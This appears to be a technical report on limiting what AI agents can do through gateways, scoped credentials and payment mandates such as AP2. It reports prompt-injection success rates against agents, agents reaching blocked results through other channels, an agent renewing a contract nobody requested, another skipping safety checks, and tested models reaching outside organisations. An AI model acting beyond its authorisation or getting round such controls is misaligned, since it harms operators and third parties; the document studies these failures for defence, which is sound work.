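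Agents can overspend even a correctly divided budget when a reply goes missing. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises two payments. A coordinating agent allows helpers A and B one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three when the user authorised only two.

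Zhu and Wang's solution reserves part of the budget before the gateway sends a request and keeps it reserved until reliable evidence shows what happened. A timeout does not count as evidence. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes off that part of the budget, even though the payment may never have happened. This enforces the limit but may leave some legitimate work undone.

The method provably keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through the gateway and the evidence about outcomes is sound. The design was tested in a simulator and by deliberately crashing a small two-process version, but not in a working business.

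### Forbidden combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential documents and send email outside the company can leak those documents. Muruaga's gateway therefore records the types of action the agent takes during a session. If the agent has read a confidential document, the gateway blocks it from sending email outside the company.

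Muruaga proves that if a prohibited outcome requires a certain pair of actions, and the rules forbid that pair, then no sequence of permitted actions can produce the outcome. Once the gateway has allowed the first action, it refuses the second. The gateway must check requests one at a time, or two helpers could each perform one of the actions at the same moment.

An agent might avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying a confidential document into an ordinary file before sending it to a colleague. Muruaga handles this by also forbidding longer sequences. In the test domains, three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences covered the outcomes Muruaga had listed.

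A single missing rule can let many attacks succeed. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules for InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, the share of data-theft attempts that succeeded rose from 0% to 39.9%. Some tasks require a forbidden pair, such as reading a contract and emailing it to a client. The operator can allow that pair before the session starts, but the agent could then misuse it.

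### How well the rules worked

Muruaga's main test used AgentDojo, in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker tries to misdirect them. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, to test the gateway as if the attacker had already fooled the model. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
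|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway stopped most of the destruction and manipulation by comparing each action with the user's declared task. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the harmful action was the same type as the task required. If a user asks for a calendar entry, for example, a rule about action types cannot distinguish the right entry from a false one. The other four exploited a missing pair.

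The gateway was much less effective against harm that takes only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 data-theft attacks, but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks still worked. To stop those, the gateway would also have to check details such as the recipient and the amount.

Agents also completed less legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. In the stricter test, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The checks took less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the lost work was due to the gateway's refusals.

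Muruaga assumes that no attacker can take over the gateway, the identity system or the log. The results also depend on the rules being complete. The history covers only one session, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it in another, and the gateway allowed this in a test. Muruaga also wrote the rules for each test domain and corrected faulty ones before the final runs, so they may fit these tests better than they would fit a real company. The code and data are public, which makes the results easier to check.

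### Effects and routes beyond the gateway

A request's details do not always show what it commits the operator to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for. A gateway could refuse payments without an approved order, if the operator had anticipated this case.

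A valid request can also rest on bad evidence. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead based on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. In production, Microsoft now blocks deletions and requires a person to approve every other change. It is developing an automatic check of the action, its target and the supporting evidence, so that people need to approve only the riskier changes.

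The outside service determines what a request does once the gateway forwards it. At Railway, one call to delete a volume also made the backups unavailable. An agent allowed to edit a software project could change the file that tells the code host which programs to run. The host would then run those programs with its own credentials, though the gateway had checked only an edit. Brooker acknowledges that the box requires tools that an agent cannot misuse in this way, and says that cloud services are already designed for hostile clients. That design mainly protects the service and its other customers, and does less for a customer whose own agent has valid access.

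Tools can also change after the operator approves them. Microsoft found that a tool server could quietly add new functions, and that the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect this. A gateway that allows everything on that server would allow the new functions too, so listing each permitted function is safer.

An agent may also achieve a blocked result without using the gateway. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel, which it has since closed. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls. An operator should therefore test a prohibition by trying to produce the blocked result through every tool and connection the agent has.

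Closing the gateway stops new requests but doesn't recall those already sent. OpenAI adds that ending a task may leave tokens valid at other services, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If an agent has scheduled a hundred payments, they will still go out after the gateway closes unless the bank lets the operator cancel them.

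## Limits that outside services enforce

A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, but the service at the other end can refuse a request whichever way it arrives. If a code host issues a token that works in only one repository, an agent that copies the token and bypasses the gateway still cannot use it to change any other repository. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for an outside service means the service itself. An operator can use only the limits the service offers, though. Payment companies have designed some very precise ones, but even those usually cap each credential separately, not all of an operator's agents together.

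### Who sets each limit

A scoped token is a credential that a service accepts only for certain resources or actions, such as reading one repository. A restricted key limits access to a service's programming interface in the same way. For example, a payment company might accept one key for looking up payments and require another for refunds. The operator chooses the scope when it creates the credential, but it can choose only from the scopes the service offers, as PocketOS found with its token for managing domains.

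Other limits apply to amounts or timing. A payment credential can have a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time. A mail provider can cap how many messages an account sends in a day, and a hosting provider can wait before carrying out a deletion.

| Limit | Who sets it | Can the operator tighten it? | Does it cover all the operator's agents together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped token or restricted key | The operator, from the service's options | Yes, as far as the options go | No, each credential has its own scope |
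| Capped payment credential | The cardholder or the operator | Yes, with a lower amount, fewer merchants or an earlier expiry | Usually not, because each credential has its own cap |
| Sending limit | The mail provider | Sometimes, and otherwise only in its own gateway | Only agents that share the mailbox or account |
| Waiting period before deletion | The service | Usually not | Yes, if every way of deleting has the delay |

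Mail providers limit sending largely to stop spam, so their caps may be far higher than a business would choose for its agent. An operator that wants a lower cap may have to count messages itself.

A scoped token confines an agent only if the agent cannot use it to create a broader one. The operator should therefore not let an agent issue credentials, even if it needs many other permissions.

### A purchase under AP2

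The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles in each purchase. A shopping agent finds the goods, a merchant sells them, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of paying. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", a screen where the user gives consent. The trusted surface must not rely on a language model. Every party must check limits with deterministic code, even if it uses a model for other work.

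The specification includes sample data for buying a pair of gold trainers. Before leaving the agent to shop alone, the user approves two signed records called open mandates. One lists the acceptable goods and merchants. The other limits the payment to $200 and one merchant. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another program cannot use them, and both expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

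The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the merchant sends a signed description of the order. The agent then creates two closed mandates, one authorising this exact order and the other this exact payment, and signs both with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider.

AP2 enforces the cap here. The credential provider must verify the signatures and compare the payment with every limit the user approved. In this example, the price is below $200, the merchant is on the list and the mandate refers to the right order, so the provider issues a payment token. The card network may make the same checks. The merchant then checks the order against the user's list of goods, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that order.

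If the trainers cost $230, the credential provider would have to refuse and return a signed receipt with an error, and the agent would never receive a token to spend. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant or the credential provider can also return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

A user can also authorise repeated purchases with a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the check as

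x + S ≤ B,

where x is the amount requested, S is the total of earlier purchases under the same mandate and B is the budget. The specification's example budget is $1,000. If the agent has already spent $850, a $200 purchase fails because the total would be $1,050, but a $150 purchase passes. After each approval, the party doing the check must add the new amount to S. Unlike a rate limit, this budget never refills.

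The specification is unclear about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. It defines the budget as a number without a unit, and the example is 1000.00. A developer who enters 100,000 to mean $1,000 in cents would authorise $100,000 if the credential provider reads the budget in dollars. An operator should test the cap with a purchase slightly above it before giving an agent a real mandate.

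### When an AP2 cap can fail

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent malicious instructions from misleading an agent. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. An attacker may still persuade the agent to buy poor goods, but the purchase must stay within the limits.

The protection is weaker against an agent that uses one mandate twice. Suppose the user approves a single purchase of up to $200 and sets no budget. A misled agent could sign two closed mandates, each for $200, and send both before either purchase is complete. AP2 requires the agent's own software to wait for a rejection before it tries again. It permits, but does not require, the credential provider, network and payment processor to reject overlapping mandates. If none of them does, the user could lose $400 despite the $200 cap.

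AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. This should work if the model has no other access to the key. However, the operator would then rely on its own software to prevent the second payment, whereas an outside limit is meant to hold even if that software fails.

The same problem arises when one company has several roles, which AP2 allows. A shopping agent's developer may also store the customer's cards and act as the credential provider. The check is then only as independent as the developer's internal systems are from each other. An operator that wants an outside limit should ask which company checks the amount against the cap, and prefer a bank or wallet that has no part in running the agent.

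A budget also covers only one mandate, so agents with separate mandates have separate budgets. AP2 does not yet specify how one shopping agent could pass part of its mandate to another, so there is no standard way to divide a single budget among several agents.

Even a single budget is hard to enforce if several companies process the purchases, because each must know what the others have approved. EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for agent payments in 2026 and invited comments until 30 September. It proposes "Intent Services", where payment companies could register what a customer has authorised and look up how much remains. According to the draft, cumulative budgets may need such a shared record. The framework is a basis for possible specifications, so operators cannot rely on it yet.

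### Simpler payment tokens

*Process payment credentials from an agent*, from the payment company Stripe, describes a simpler credential called a shared payment token. The token lets one seller charge a customer's card without seeing the card number. The business running the agent sets the token's currency, maximum amount and expiry time, and can revoke it at any time. Stripe labels the feature a private preview, so not every business can use it.

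The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 for 24 hours and records how much the seller has already charged. Documentation from Lago, a billing software company, says the payment fails if the seller tries to use an expired or exhausted token. Stripe also lets a business choose an interval after which the allowance resets. A $10 token that resets every day could cost $300 over 30 days, so an operator that wants a fixed total should leave this option off.

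Stripe enforces the cap on a token, but anyone with the business's secret key can set that cap. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows a program using this key to create a token and set its cap. If a payment were refused, an agent that held the key could issue a new token with a higher cap. The operator should keep the key in a gateway and give the agent, at most, the finished token.

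OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a token that can be used only once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to $100, one merchant and one checkout session. Someone who stole such a token could do little with it. But an agent could still request a hundred tokens for a hundred purchases, so the operator also needs to limit how many tokens the agent can get.

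### Why some services offer better limits than others

Card companies have a financial reason to restrict agents, because they often have to handle disputes when a purchase goes wrong. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided that the agent is registered and sends the company the customer's approved instructions. This gives American Express a stronger reason to block mistaken purchases, since it may have to cover the ones it lets through.

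In October, American Express published a framework for collecting customers' instructions to their agents. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the customer approves limits, such as the merchant and maximum budget, before the agent buys anything. The agent then receives a payment credential with the same limits, which it uses at the checkout instead of the card number. The card issuer can compare the purchase with the instructions in advance, rather than learning of them afterwards as it would in an ordinary dispute.

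ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations when American Express published it. The company has not yet published full terms for its protection, and it may reject claims that depend on subjective words such as "best". This restriction is sensible because a computer can check whether a hotel costs less than $200 but not whether it is nice. ABC Money also cites a survey in which 60% of respondents worried that an agent would overspend. Card companies that want customers to use agents therefore have a commercial reason to offer caps, and Visa and Mastercard are building their own tools.

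Merchants have a reason to check what the customer approved, because under OpenAI's specification they and their payment companies remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses). But merchants also earn more from larger orders, so they have little reason to encourage a tight budget.

The incentive is weaker for a code host or cloud provider, because if a customer's agent uses a valid token to delete the customer's own data, the customer usually bears the loss. Finer permissions also take work to build and can confuse people who just want their software to run. The provider may still act to protect its reputation, as Railway did when it extended its deletion delay after PocketOS's public complaint. A mail provider has good reason to stop bulk spam, because other providers may block its servers over it, but one confidential attachment sent to the wrong person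 harms the provider far less.

Because of these differences, the best limits may not be where the operator faces the greatest risk. A company could have an exact cap on office supplies but only an all-or-nothing token for its production database. It should compare the available limits before choosing a provider, because moving the data later may be expensive.

### Standards for agents' identity and permissions

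Common standards would make narrow permissions easier to request and offer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. In *Back to the Future*, the first of two follow-up posts, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST warns against "credential sharing, relying on static tokens, granting overly broad access" and overusing human approvals, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

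The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October and sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it cannot alter. The agent's permissions should also be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide.

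Developers can already use some of the parts. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the first post, lists several that NIST considers relevant:

- Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a detailed permission, such as one payment to one merchant, instead of general access.
- Transaction Tokens carry information about what the user authorised through a chain of services.
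- AuthZEN gives programs a standard way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action.
- DPoP ties a token to its proper holder, so that a thief cannot simply reuse it.

NIST also expects people to approve requests carelessly if agents ask too often, as Claude Code's users did. It mentions one alternative, a "flight plan" that lists the permitted actions in advance so software can stop the agent if it departs from them. An open mandate in AP2 works similarly, since the user approves the limits once and the credential provider checks each purchase against them.

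Work on internet standards is at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the standards that let computers communicate, and anyone can submit a proposal to it as an Internet-Draft. OpenAI's August 2026 guide cites version 03 of one such draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues. The guide describes it as an individual draft and a work in progress, not an IETF standard, so services do not have to follow it and its contents could change.

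NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse. They are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, which is useful for any operator, but this aim does not cover mistakes an agent makes with its own valid token.

Standards also cannot supply a permission that a provider has not built.

### One agent with four outside systems

OpenAI's guide defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. An operator can estimate that effect separately for each service.

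Suppose a small shop has an agent that updates product files in a cloud account, repairs the shop's website, emails customers and buys supplies. The shop takes ten minutes to notice a fault and revoke the agent's access to all four systems. The ten minutes and the limits for storage, code and email are illustrative. The payment limits are the example values in AP2's specification.

| System | Enforcement point | Limit | Worst case in ten minutes | What stays open |
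|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The storage service, which checks the agent's permissions | 12,000 files that the agent may read and overwrite but not delete | 12,000 files overwritten | Who receives copies of the files |
| Code host | The host, which checks the token and the rules for the main branch | One repository, 20 commits a minute, and a person's approval for the main branch | 200 commits on other branches, none on the main branch | What automated programs do with the new code |
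| Email | The mail provider's outgoing server | 500 messages a day, with each recipient counted separately | 1,000 messages, if the daily count resets during the ten minutes | What recipients do with the messages |
| Payment token | The credential provider | $200 per purchase and $1,000 in total | $1,000 spent | Whether sellers accept returns |

The cloud entry depends on how many files the agent can reach, not on how fast it works. Overwriting 20 files a second would be enough to damage all 12,000. The shop can restore them if the storage service keeps earlier versions and the agent lacks permission to delete those versions or turn versioning off.

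A provider's default limits would not help much here. EC2, for example, allows a burst of 100 requests to delete disk backups, plus 5 more per second. An agent with permission to delete backups could therefore delete 3,100 in ten minutes, which is probably every backup the shop has.

A commit is a saved set of changes to code. The figure of 200 is correct only if each request creates one commit. Developers often send many commits in one request, and if the agent can too, a limit on requests does not limit commits. The limit on the main branch, from which the shop publishes its website, is more useful. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a coding agent may propose a repair but may not merge it into the product. This limit can still fail if the host automatically uses powerful credentials to run code from other branches.

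The number of emails an agent sends is a poor guide to the harm they do. One message with the shop's customer list attached could be worse than 999 harmless duplicates. Once a message arrives, the recipient can forward it, publish it or act on false information in it, and the mail provider can't prevent this. If the agent only needs to write to existing customers, restricting recipients would help more than lowering the daily limit.

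The payment entry allows for five purchases of $200, assuming that one credential provider keeps the running total and counts each purchase before approving the next.

If the shop ran 20 such agents, some entries would grow and others would not. If each agent had its own mandate and mailbox, together they could spend $20,000 and send 20,000 messages. If the code host limited each token separately, they could make 4,000 commits, though still none on the main branch. But if all 20 worked on the same files, they could still overwrite at most 12,000. An operator adding agents should look first at the limits that apply to each credential separately.

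The shop can't sensibly add the four entries together. A dollar value for a leaked customer list would be a guess, and it could obscure that the shop can recover its files but not the list. Separate figures are more useful because the shop can see from them which limit to tighten.

All of them depend on staff revoking the agent's access at four companies within ten minutes. Any credential they forget keeps working. OpenAI recommends practising the revocation before giving an agent broad autonomy. A practice run would show the shop whether ten minutes is realistic.

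### Organisations with no agreement

Everyone in the shop example has some relationship with the agent's operator, even the people who receive its emails. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had reached three real organisations. Those organisations had no part in designing the tests and no agreed limit to rely on.

NIST and two other US agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents undermine the limits on a task during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop undesired behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach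 leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The objection has some merit, because an organisation outside the test cannot see the developer's monitoring or revoke the agent's access to the developer's systems. Standards for agent identity would help it recognise agents that identify themselves, but an agent that has escaped its limits may use a stolen password or not identify itself. The organisation's own limits must therefore apply to every caller, whether or not it appears to be an agent.
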